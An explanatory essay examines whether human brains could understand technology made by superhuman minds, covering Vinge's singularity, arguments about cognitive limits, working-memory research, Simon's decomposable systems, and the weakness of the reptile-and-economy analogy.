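# Whether human brains can understand superhuman technology

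## The claim that human brains cannot follow superhuman technology

Superhuman technology means devices, methods and institutions created by minds well beyond human ability. Those minds might be artificial intelligences, people with enhanced brains, or networks of people and computers that think as one. Their technology could include, for example, a new way of proving theorems, or a market or legal system built on principles no human had thought of.

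Some writers hold that people will never understand superhuman technology, however patiently someone explains it. They argue that a human brain can form only certain ideas, and that the work of greater minds will depend on ideas it cannot form. People would then live among the new devices roughly as reptiles would live in a modern economy, feeling its effects without any notion of a price or a loan.

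### Vinge's singularity

The best-known form of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the change to the centre of a black hole and called it a singularity. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records no earlier use of the word in this sense.

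He set out the idea at length ten years later, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain.

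Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection does. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" trials in their heads. Vinge thought that minds running such trials at far higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. Existing models of the world would fail, and "a new reality" would rule. He saw an early sign of this in his fellow science-fiction writers, who met "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully.

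Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. A human-like mind running at a million times human speed would produce inventions faster than anyone could study them, but each invention would consist of ideas that a human mind can have. Only strong superhumanity gives a reason to expect ideas that people cannot form at all.

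Vinge weakened his claim over time. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in Wired, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, in an exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, he said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described it as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". "Less understandable" allows for understanding with more effort, which "completely unknowable" rules out. The economist Robin Hanson complained in the 1998 exchange that the concept seemed to amount to big changes once superhumans arrive.

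Vinge also made an exception, which his readers often forget, for people who enhance their own minds. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), another interview with Wired, he said that Mark Twain, brought forward to the present, would catch up in a day or two, whereas nobody could explain the modern world to a goldfish. The world after the singularity would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", but not to people who had joined their minds closely to computers. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) allowed that for people who were themselves growing smarter, the change might be "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". Vinge, the best-known source for the claim, therefore did not assert that humans and their enhanced successors could never understand superhuman technology.

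### The argument in four premises

Vinge argued mostly by analogy. To reach the conclusion that people can never understand superhuman technology, an argument has to go through four steps:

1. Human comprehension depends on a neocortex of fixed capacity. (The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which does much of the work of perception, language and reasoning.)
2. A fixed capacity leaves some concepts permanently out of reach.
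3. Superhuman technology will rest on such concepts.
4. No teaching, tool or enhancement brings them within reach.

The conclusion holds if and only if all four claims are true. One claim does not establish the next, though the gaps between them are easy to miss. A fixed neocortex might limit how much a person can think about at once without limiting what that person can eventually think about, much as a small desk limits how many pages can lie open but not the length of the book. Even if some concepts are beyond human reach, superhuman engineers may not need them. They could build a machine with a trillion parts, each working on textbook principles, that is simply too large for a person to follow.

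The argument depends heavily on the last premise, because people have not relied on their brains alone since they learned to write. Vinge drops this premise when enhancement counts as help. So does the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to extend the neocortex with computers.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has come closest to a scholarly defence of the middle two premises. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced systems will make some decisions whose fully accurate explanations no human could completely understand. "We are simply not smart enough to understand certain concepts," he writes. He observes that harder university subjects demand higher test scores, and that adults give a five-year-old a simplified account of where babies come from. He sees a similar gap, perhaps a larger one, between a superintelligence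 and an adult. He reasons that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everybody, since nobody has ever tested so high. He also argues that because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have far more, no human could fully understand those minds.

These arguments are weaker than they look. Test scores show that people differ in what they learn readily, but not that some concepts are beyond anyone's reach however long they study. The five-year-old will follow the full account ten years later, with an older brain and some schooling. The counting argument depends on the word "fully". Yampolskiy's own example of an inexplicable decision is a lender's program that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. A list of every weight would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone understand the decision, while an explanation that mentioned only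 the two weightiest facts would be clear but incomplete. That is a real difficulty for the applicant, but it also arises with ordinary software, and it doesn't show that mortgage lending rests on concepts the human brain cannot form.

### Four things called understanding

Yampolskiy's standard is complete understanding of a perfectly accurate explanation, which is stricter than anything people usually mean by "understand". They use the word for at least four achievements, and a mobile phone can illustrate all four.

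The easiest kind of understanding is knowing how to use a technology. A six-year-old can unlock a phone, call a grandparent and follow the blue dot on the map without knowing anything about how the phone works.

Verifying that it works takes a little more. A walker who doubts the blue dot on a phone's map can compare it with the street sign on the corner, and repeat the test on a hundred streets. The walker then has good reason to trust the phone's position without knowing how the phone finds it.

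The next kind of understanding is following the explanation step by step. Satellites broadcast the time from their clocks. The phone measures how late each signal arrives, multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance, and finds the one place that fits all the distances. The clocks in orbit gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, because weaker gravity speeds them up by more than their motion slows them down. Light covers some 11 kilometres in that time, so engineers have to build in a correction from Einstein's theory of relativity. A patient reader can check each step and agree with it.

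Understanding a technology as a whole is different again. Someone who understands satellite positioning in this way sees why the designers chose this arrangement over others, and can say, before doing any calculation, what would go wrong if one part changed. Few people understand positioning this way, and probably nobody understands an entire phone this way, since its radio, battery chemistry, processor and operating system belong to separate professions. Damien Sullivan, a contributor to the 1998 exchange with Vinge, remarked that he already heard people say no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel.

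The claim has to mean that people could not follow an explanation of superhuman technology. They might still find the technology pleasant to use, since a clever designer could make it so, and they might find ways to verify that it does its job. The claim also has to mean more than that no one person could grasp the whole technology, because that is already true of airliners, and no one thinks the gap between passengers and airliners is unbridgeable.

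A mathematical result from May 2026 shows that verifying a proof is different from understanding it. A general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day that checked the argument. They reported that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before other mathematicians could absorb it. Park distinguishes the proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. In this case understanding came quickly because the proof used tools from number theory that the experts already knew.

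### What "unbridgeable" asserts

*The end of science?* (2020), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis, is the most careful work on what a limit to understanding could be. It responds to "new mysterians" such as Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's inherent inability to form the concepts some theory requires. Boudry and colleagues object that the mysterians conflate several kinds of limit, and they draw three distinctions.

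One distinction is between representational access and intuitive understanding. People have representational access to something when they can state and use an accurate theory of it. They have intuitive understanding when they also grasp directly what the theory means. (The 2020 paper calls this "imaginative understanding"; Boudry and Vlerick (2018), in *The end of inquiry?*, called it "intuitive".) Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way people picture a cube, but its properties follow from a simple rule. Dragging a square through a third dimension makes a cube, and dragging a cube through a fourth makes a tesseract. The corners double from 8 to 16. The cube's 12 edges also double, and each of its 8 corners traces a new edge, which gives 12 + 12 + 8 = 32. Anyone who follows this can describe a tesseract accurately without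 being able to picture it.

Space-time curvature is a practical example, since phones rely on our understanding of it to determine their position. Quantum mechanics is a harder case because its predictions are extremely accurate, yet it is known for baffling even physicists. Boudry and colleagues use it to pose a dilemma for the mysterians. If humans count as closed to the quantum world, then a science can flourish despite closure, and the doctrine is much less troubling. If they don't, then feeling baffled is poor evidence of closure anywhere else.

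A limit on human understanding could also be hard or soft. A hard limit would stop progress regardless of effort, while a soft limit would make each step harder than the last without making any particular step impossible. Boudry and colleagues think a soft limit is much more likely, and quote the physicist Max Planck, who observed that every advance in science makes the next task more difficult.

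They also distinguish what bare brains can understand from what brains can understand with aids, or "scaffolds". Photographic film lets people detect X-rays, which their eyes cannot see. Equations and computers let climate scientists model the atmosphere, which none of them could do in their head. Other people are the most important scaffold. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle found by a very large collaboration, but the community of physicists does.

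Each distinction has two sides, so "people will not understand it" can mean eight different things. The weakest is that an unaided person will find the technology slow going and counterintuitive. That is nearly certain, and it was true of the idea that the Earth moves. The strongest is that people equipped with every book, instrument, computer, colleague and enhancement that could ever exist will reach a point where they can make no further progress, even towards stating a correct theory. Anyone who calls the gap unbridgeable is asserting a hard limit on aided understanding. A milder version of that claim is that people could state the theory but would never develop an intuitive feel for it, which is still much stronger than saying they will be baffled at first.

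Evidence for the weak reading gives little support to the strong one. Boudry and colleagues go further and put the burden of proof on the pessimist, who must show that no possible combination of aids, including aids nobody has yet invented, would bring people closer to an answer. That demand is fair to McGinn, who declares a particular problem, consciousness, insoluble. It fits the claim about superhuman technology less well, because a person who expects some concepts to be beyond human reach cannot be asked to produce one. Failing to prove that a limit exists also does not prove that there is none. Boudry and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out an abrupt end to inquiry, but without the proof they demand, nobody can be confident in the strong reading.

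A soft limit could still leave people behind for good. Suppose a diligent student could learn to understand any superhuman invention in five years, but a thousand new ones appeared each week. The student would never catch up, even though no single invention was beyond them. Vinge's weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running at great speed, would produce this situation. The problem would be serious, but it would come from a shortage of time. More students, better teachers or a slower pace would ease it, but would not help with concepts that a human mind cannot form.

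### Unpredictable, unfamiliar, incomprehensible

Writers who argue that superhuman technology will be incomprehensible often give evidence only that it will be unpredictable. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses the stock example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted each move. They still knew what the machine was designed to do and how the game would probably end.

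Suppose an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make next, and a device that picks moves at random according to those probabilities then replaces Deep Blue. The observer expects the same of both players on any one turn, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and the random device to lose. So an observer can know what a player is trying to do without knowing its next move. Prediction can also succeed without understanding. Hal Finney, another contributor to the 1998 exchange, noted that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, though he doubted that insects understand anything.

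Vinge's path to the singularity began when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who cannot invent what a smarter mind would invent has reached a limit on prediction. Whether a reader could understand the invention once somebody had described it is a separate question, and science-fiction writers' inability to foresee such inventions is not evidence either way. Yampolskiy, though pessimistic, also distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility.

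Unfamiliarity can also be mistaken for incomprehensibility. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* gives the example of a tenth-century person who wants to cool a house and might think of diverting a stream through the living room. Shown an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, this person would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity drives a compressor. These facts could be taught, so the person is in the same position as Mark Twain but has more to learn.

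Forecasts of a very strange future often describe changes that people could still understand. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. They double their number every year, then every six months, until there are ten trillion of them by 2075, alongside as many digital minds doing research. The result would be unlike anything in history, but a reader can follow every step with some arithmetic and a rough idea of mining. The essay even allows that the new reality may "feel natural" to people who live through it day by day. Whether people could understand what the digital minds discover is a separate question.

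The claim requires technology that humans could not understand even after it was explained to them, with as much time and help as they wanted. An air conditioner is like this for a chimpanzee, which can feel the cool air and learn to press the button, but could never be taught how the compressor works. The LessWrong article leaves open whether any useful field of knowledge is like this for humans.

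## How much the human brain can hold in mind at once

The first premise of the argument is that human comprehension depends on a neocortex of fixed capacity. Psychologists have measured such capacities since the 1950s and found them small. A person can keep about four separate items in mind, relate about four variables to one another, and make the equivalent of about ten yes-or-no choices a second. These measurements don't show whether the same limits restrict what a person can eventually understand.

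### The neocortex and the rest of the brain

The human neocortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick, with its neurons in six layers. Different areas have different functions, and a person who loses an area loses its function. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) notes that a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind someone in one part of the visual field. Strokes in parts of the left hemisphere can take away the ability to speak or to understand speech. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, may talk normally but be unable to carry out a simple plan.

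The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the nuclei in samples. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives averages of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain and 16 billion for the cerebral cortex, nearly all of which is neocortex. It also reports that some people have at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. The averages are rough, and Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the whole-brain total could lie anywhere between 61 and 99 billion.

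According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain follows the same proportions as other primate brains and stands out only in how many neurons it has. But a neuron count is a poor measure of understanding. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. All but about six billion were in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Counting only cortical neurons may not settle the matter either, because the estimates can conflict. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) notes that some estimates give whales more cortical neurons than humans, while another counting method predicts only a few billion.

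Reasoning also needs structures outside the neocortex. Parts of the cerebellum work with the prefrontal cortex rather than with the areas that control movement, and the superior colliculus, a small structure in the midbrain, seems to help direct attention. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can still converse and solve puzzles, but they cannot form lasting memories of new events, which would make a long course of study hopeless. Nobody can work out from this anatomy how much a person can understand, so the evidence for a fixed capacity has to come from experiments on people thinking.

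### Four items, four variables

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment. In the first, people identified single sensations. Irwin Pollack played tones and asked listeners to label each one with a number. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Even when Pollack used more tones, most listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. That amounts to about 2.5 bits of information, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

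In the second kind of experiment, people repeated back a list they had just heard. Miller concluded that the number of items limits this immediate memory, almost regardless of how much information each item carries. He had guessed that it, too, would hold a fixed amount of information. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in all. If 23 bits were the limit, they could also repeat 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each, but only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. They managed about nine binary digits (nine bits) and about five words (50 bits). Miller suspected it was a coincidence that seven appeared in both kinds of experiment.

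Later work lowered the estimate of seven items. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people reach seven by silently grouping or rehearsing items. When experimenters prevent this, by showing too much at once or by making people repeat a single word aloud while they take in the list, the average falls to about four, with a range of three to five. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that items are lost because they fade with time rather than because memory runs out of room, and that each type of material has its own limit. These views differ on the mechanism and the exact number, but none implies that people have a large working memory.

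Holding four items in mind is easier than seeing how they affect one another, which understanding usually requires. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposed measuring capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process. For example, fertiliser helps crops more in wet years than in dry ones. That difference is larger on clay than on sand. The gap between clay and sand is larger for wheat than for barley, and this last contrast is stronger for autumn sowing than for spring. Most readers lose track somewhere in that last sentence, which brings the number of interacting variables to five.

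In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues gave 30 academics graphs of interactions among two to five made-up variables. The academics were used to reading such data. Each problem included an incomplete description, which they had to finish correctly. The researchers chose interactions because the effect of each variable depends on all the others, so people cannot easily split the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, the academics did no better than chance. "I kept losing information," one of them said, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005).

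People with too much to keep in mind do not always notice that they have stopped understanding it. In a news release from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford warned that a worker with too many variables to handle may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. Someone studying a superhuman design could likewise understand a simpler version and mistake it for the real one.

### Chunking

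People get round the four-item limit by chunking, which means treating a familiar group of items as one item. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. His example, adapted from Miller, is the string "fbicbsibmirs". It has twelve letters, but a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember. Chunking depends on long-term memory, so it would not help someone who had never heard of these organisations.

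People can also learn chunks for a particular purpose. Miller gives the example of the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110, which can be split into groups of three as 101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110. Only eight such groups are possible, so a person can number them 0 to 7 and remember the sequence as 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6. In an experiment Miller describes, the psychologist Sidney Smith taught such codes to twenty people for five or ten minutes. All of them improved, but by less than he had expected, apparently because they missed new digits while still translating the old ones. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits after one hearing by fitting more digits into each chunk, without holding more chunks.

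Chunks can also contain other chunks. If one chunk stands for four others, each of those stands for four more, and so on, then after ten levels the top chunk covers 4<sup>10</sup> items, or 1,048,576. Someone who has learned this structure only has to think about four chunks at a time. They pick one, recall the four it stands for, and pick again, so ten choices lead from the top chunk to any item at the bottom.

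The structure contains 349,525 chunks (1 + 4 + 16 and so on, up to 4<sup>9</sup>). At one minute per chunk, a student would need about 5,800 hours to learn it, or roughly three years of full-time work. Time is a soft limit, because a structure twice as large would take twice as long to learn, but no step would involve more than four things.

### When a system has no useful parts

Chunking works only when a person can ignore the inside of a chunk while using it. It fails, for example, on a box with twenty switches and a lamp that lights for about half of the switch settings, chosen at random. The switches have 2<sup>20</sup> possible settings, again 1,048,576. Knowing the positions of nineteen switches does not tell an observer whether the lamp is lit, because the effect of the twentieth depends on all the others. A person therefore cannot study the switches four at a time. They can only look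 up each setting in a table, even though the box has far fewer components than the million-item hierarchy.

The random box is hard because it has no pattern, not just because its switches interact. If the lamp lit whenever an odd number of switches were up, every switch would still matter in every setting, but the rule would fit in one sentence. A person could apply it by moving along the row and remembering only "odd" or "even". A superhuman mind might memorise the random box's table, but it would find no explanation that people had missed.

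The serious difficulty for human understanding is a system between these two cases. It has a pattern, but the pattern relates nine or ten things at once, and nobody has found a way to break it into smaller relations. A mind with a larger working memory might find the pattern obvious.

How often this happens depends on how systems are built. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of the favourable case in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently over a short time, and over a long time it responds only to the overall state of the others.

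Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. If there are four rooms of four cubicles, an observer begins with sixteen temperatures, too many to hold in mind. After a few hours the observer needs only four, one for each room.

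A small working memory is therefore enough to understand a nearly decomposable system. A person can study the inside of one part, then treat that part as a single item while studying how it connects to the rest. This structure also makes problems easier to solve. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, the burglar could solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts.

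Simon also argued that we should expect complex things to have parts, because things built from stable parts are more likely to get finished. In his example, two watchmakers assemble watches of a thousand pieces, and whenever a customer interrupts, whatever is unfinished falls apart. One builds stable units of ten pieces and joins those together, while the other builds the whole watch in one go. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each piece, the first watchmaker finishes nine out of every ten units attempted, while the second finishes about 44 watches in a million attempts. Simon calculated that the second would take 4,000 times as long per watch. The correct figure is about 2,000, and course notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with spotting the error.

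This reasoning applies only partly to superhuman engineers. They too would want to test, repair and reuse components. But a designer who could hold thousands of interacting pieces in mind and never lost unfinished work would have less need to keep the pieces separate.

Simon also wrote that if important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchical, they may "escape our observation and our understanding". The world may look decomposable partly because people fail to notice the parts that are not. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon "a little optimistic" even about the systems people do study. Connections that cut across a hierarchy are often nonlinear, so a weak one can have large effects that are hard to predict. Some technologies will therefore be nearly decomposable and others may not be, and the size of human working memory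 does not determine which.

### Ten bits a second

If understanding a complex system takes many small steps, the speed of those steps matters. Zheng and Meister estimate that speed at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist copying a manuscript makes about ten keystrokes a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Feats of memory give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 12 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards implies 18 bits a second.

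Estimates of how fast people process information run from about 5 bits a second, for pressing the right key when a lamp flashes, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of ten bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. That is still tiny compared with the billion or more bits a second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses, but not how hard they press it.

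The main objection is to that way of counting. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would give a much higher rate. He accepts the figure for conscious tasks, which include following an explanation, so his objection gives little reason to think people can follow one faster than the estimate implies.

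The rate does not measure how difficult a thought is. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces five bits, less than a hundredth of a bit a second, and may have thought very deeply. The chess example does show that conscious thought runs in sequence. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, and that nobody has convincingly explained why a brain with billions of neurons works this way.

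The rate does limit how much one person can take in. Someone absorbing 10 bits a second for a hundred years, without sleep, would take in about 30 billion bits, or just under four gigabytes. At one bit per character, that is about 60,000 books of 100,000 words each. The brain would probably not run out of storage first, because Zheng and Meister put the upper bound on what its connections could hold at about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. A theory that nobody could state in fewer than 60,000 books would therefore be too long for any one person to learn, even if every page were easy. A short description is not necessarily understandable either. A person could absorb the random box's table in only 29 hours at this rate, but would understand nothing from memorizing the list.

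Within a lifetime, the measured limits do not prevent a person from starting each step of thought where the last one ended. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem runs to more than a hundred pages, and no reader holds all of it in mind at once. Each line relies on a few earlier results, and once a reader has worked through a result, they can use it as a single item. The experiments therefore support the first premise only in a narrow form. They show a limit on what a person can do in a single unaided step, but do not by themselves show a limit on what a long sequence of steps can reach. Tests of memory cannot settle whether enough small steps could reach every idea, because that is a question about computation.

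To show that a small working memory sets a permanent limit, the pessimist needs an idea that a person must grasp all at once and can't work through in smaller steps. The five-way interactions that Halford's academics failed to interpret come closest. But if each of the five variables has two values, there are only 32 cases. A person could work through them one at a time on paper and describe the pattern correctly without ever grasping it all at once. That person would have representational access to the pattern but no intuitive understanding of it.

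## Comparing humans with reptiles trying to understand an economy

People who expect superhuman technology to be incomprehensible often compare humans facing it to reptiles trying to understand a modern economy. The comparison has no clear author, and the animal varies. Vinge used a goldfish, and *Accelerando II*, a blog essay about the singularity, uses a slug trying to understand human civilisation. The reptile version deserves the closest look because it includes a reason for the gap in understanding. Humans have a neocortex and reptiles don't, so it is natural to suppose that a superhuman mind would have some further component that humans lack.

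The comparison amounts to this argument:

1. A reptile can never understand an economy, even if it spends its whole life in one.
2. It fails because it has the wrong kind of brain.
3. Human brains fall short of superhuman minds in the same way that reptile brains fall short of human ones.
4. Humans will therefore never understand superhuman technology.

Hardly anyone would dispute that reptiles can't understand an economy. A gecko living in the wall of a bank may eat the insects that gather at the lights, and go hungry when the bank fails and the lights go out, but nobody could explain to it what had happened. However, this is evidence about whether humans can understand superhuman technology only if the reason reptiles fail to understand economies also applies to people.

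### What lizards can learn

One possible reason is that reptiles act on fixed instincts and hardly learn at all. Experiments have ruled this out.

*A Comparative Study of Habitat Complexity, Neuroanatomy, and Cognitive Behavior* (Powell, 2012) describes a test that Powell and the biologist Manuel Leal ran on six *Anolis evermanni*, small tree lizards from Puerto Rico. These lizards normally wait for an insect to move and then strike it from above. Leal and Powell put a dead fly larva in a small well and covered it with a tight-fitting blue disc, so the lizards could not see movement or reach the larva by striking from above. Each lizard had one attempt a day. Four of the six learned to remove the disc, in 19 to 39 attempts. They either bit its edge and lifted it or levered it up with their snouts, which nobody had reported these lizards doing in the wild. The other two kept striking the disc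 from above.

The four successful lizards then had to choose between the blue disc and a plain yellow one, and later between the blue disc and one with yellow and blue rings. Together they made one mistake. Finally, Leal and Powell moved the food to the ringed disc. Two lizards learned to switch, after 64 and 65 attempts. The other two kept removing the blue disc, found nothing, and eventually stopped trying.

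Leal and Powell concluded that the species was about as flexible as some birds and mammals known for flexibility. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2011), in *On the flexibility of lizards' cognition*, questioned this by applying the experiment's own standard, that individual animals should solve several kinds of problem. Only two of the six lizards had solved every problem in the series.

Powell later gave similar tasks to three species of anole. *Anolis evermanni* did well again, a second species needed more attempts, and only one individual of the third species managed either task. Differences in the relative size of their brains, or of particular brain regions, did not explain the results. But *Anolis evermanni* was less afraid of new objects, and Powell thinks this may be why it did better. If so, some of the other lizards may have failed because they were nervous, and their scores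 are weak evidence of what their brains could do.

Lizards can also solve problems outside the laboratory. In *Thinking outside the box*, Storks and Leal tested wild *Anolis sagrei* in the Bahamas by tying a live maggot inside a short transparent tunnel with open ends. These lizards usually sprint straight at moving prey, which here meant running into the plastic. Of the 17 that took part, nine learned to go round to an opening. Those nine bumped into the plastic less often with experience, so they were learning to hold back a strong habit.

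Some reptiles can learn by watching others. In *Social learning by imitation in a reptile (Pogona vitticeps)*, Kis, Huber and Wilkinson (2014) trained a female bearded dragon, an Australian lizard, to slide a door open with her head to reach food. They then showed an 11-second video of her to eight other bearded dragons. According to Live Science's *'Copycat' Bearded Dragons Mimic Their Peers*, all eight opened the door, while four control animals did not. The University of Lincoln's *Lincoln research showcased on BBC’s Ingenious Animals* explains that the controls had seen the door open with no sign of how to move it. *First evidence that reptiles can learn through imitation* (2014) adds that all eight lizards made the demonstrator's sliding head movement and none of the controls did. This suggests that the lizards copied an action and had not just noticed food behind the door.

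Lizards still cannot understand an economy, but an inability to learn does not explain why. In every task, the animal could see an object, push it or walk around it, and eat the food on the other side. A price is not a physical object, and it depends on the decisions of people who are mostly elsewhere.

### The "reptilian brain"

According to the second statement in the argument, the type of brain is to blame. The best-known version of that idea comes from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who from the 1960s described the human brain as three brains stacked in the order they evolved. The oldest was a "reptilian" brain that handled instinct. Early mammals added a "limbic" brain for emotion, and later mammals added the neocortex for reasoning. In this model, a reptile has only the first of these brains, and it is easy to imagine a superhuman mind with a fourth.

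MacLean's model is wrong about how brains evolved. The lines leading to humans and lizards separated more than 300 million years ago, and the brains in both have kept changing since. All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. It forms the neocortex in mammals and is organised differently in reptiles and birds, so mammals did not add the neocortex to a finished reptile brain. Powell measured several parts of the pallium in his anoles, including three that anatomists call cortex.

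In 2018, Maria Antonietta Tosches and colleagues compared the pallium of reptiles and mammals. They recorded which genes were active in each of thousands of cells from turtles and bearded dragons to identify the cell's type. The neurons that inhibit other neurons fell into the same main classes in reptiles as in mammals, so the common ancestor of both groups probably had them already. The neurons that excite other neurons differed more, and those in the layers of the mammalian neocortex seem to be new types that evolved through changes to older genetic programs. The neocortex is thus a reworked version of a structure that lizards also have.

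Crows reason well without a neocortex, which suggests that reasoning doesn't depend on those new cells. Much of a crow's pallium consists of dense clusters of neurons, with nothing like the six layers of the neocortex. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull grubs out of wood. *Innovation and behavioral flexibility in wild redfronted lemurs (Eulemur rufifrons)* describes an experiment that gave keas, a kind of New Zealand parrot, and New Caledonian crows a box of food with four ways in. Whenever a bird mastered one way, the researchers blocked it, and the bird had to find another. One crow and one kea mastered all four.

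Neuron numbers may explain reasoning ability better than brain layers do. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that crows and large parrots have as many neurons in the forebrain as some monkeys with much larger brains. Good reasoning seems to have evolved at least twice, with different arrangements of cells.

This makes the second statement doubtful. A lizard's brain is inadequate for economics, but the reason may not be that it lacks a neocortex. The idea of a fourth storey is also less convincing, because it assumed that each advance in understanding requires a new organ. A superhuman mind might differ from a human one mainly in size, speed or training, in which case MacLean's storeys would be a poor guide to it. The first premise of the larger argument, that human comprehension depends on a neocortex of fixed capacity, still holds in a simpler form. Humans reason with a neocortex,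 but any limit comes from its capacity, not its layered structure.

### Whether minds form a ladder

The third statement ranks reptiles, humans and superhuman minds on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objects that no such scale exists. He compares it with the old picture of evolution as a ladder, on which fish turn into reptiles, reptiles into mammals and mammals into humans, each smarter than the last. Biologists replaced the ladder with a branching tree, and every species alive today has been evolving for the same length of time. Kelly also thinks intelligence consists of many abilities that can vary separately. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do.

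Foresight Institute's *the black box fallacy* makes a related criticism of writers who draw a line with cockroaches on the left and humans in the middle, then claim that superintelligence must be at the far right. The essay compares this to explaining living things by an intelligent designer. Both use a mind as the explanation without saying how that mind works.

Some animal experiments support Kelly. *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* reports on a task in which an animal was offered food on two plates and could eat from both only if it started with the right one. Once an animal had learned which plate to start with, the researchers reversed the rule. All six adult cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, learned the new rule within ten sessions. So did seven of eight capuchin monkeys, but only one of three orangutans and neither of two chimpanzees.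 There were so few apes that the difference in learning speed was statistically significant only when the researchers treated orangutans and chimpanzees as one group. The task also suited the wrasse, which eat parasites off larger fish and often have to choose which to serve first because some will not wait.

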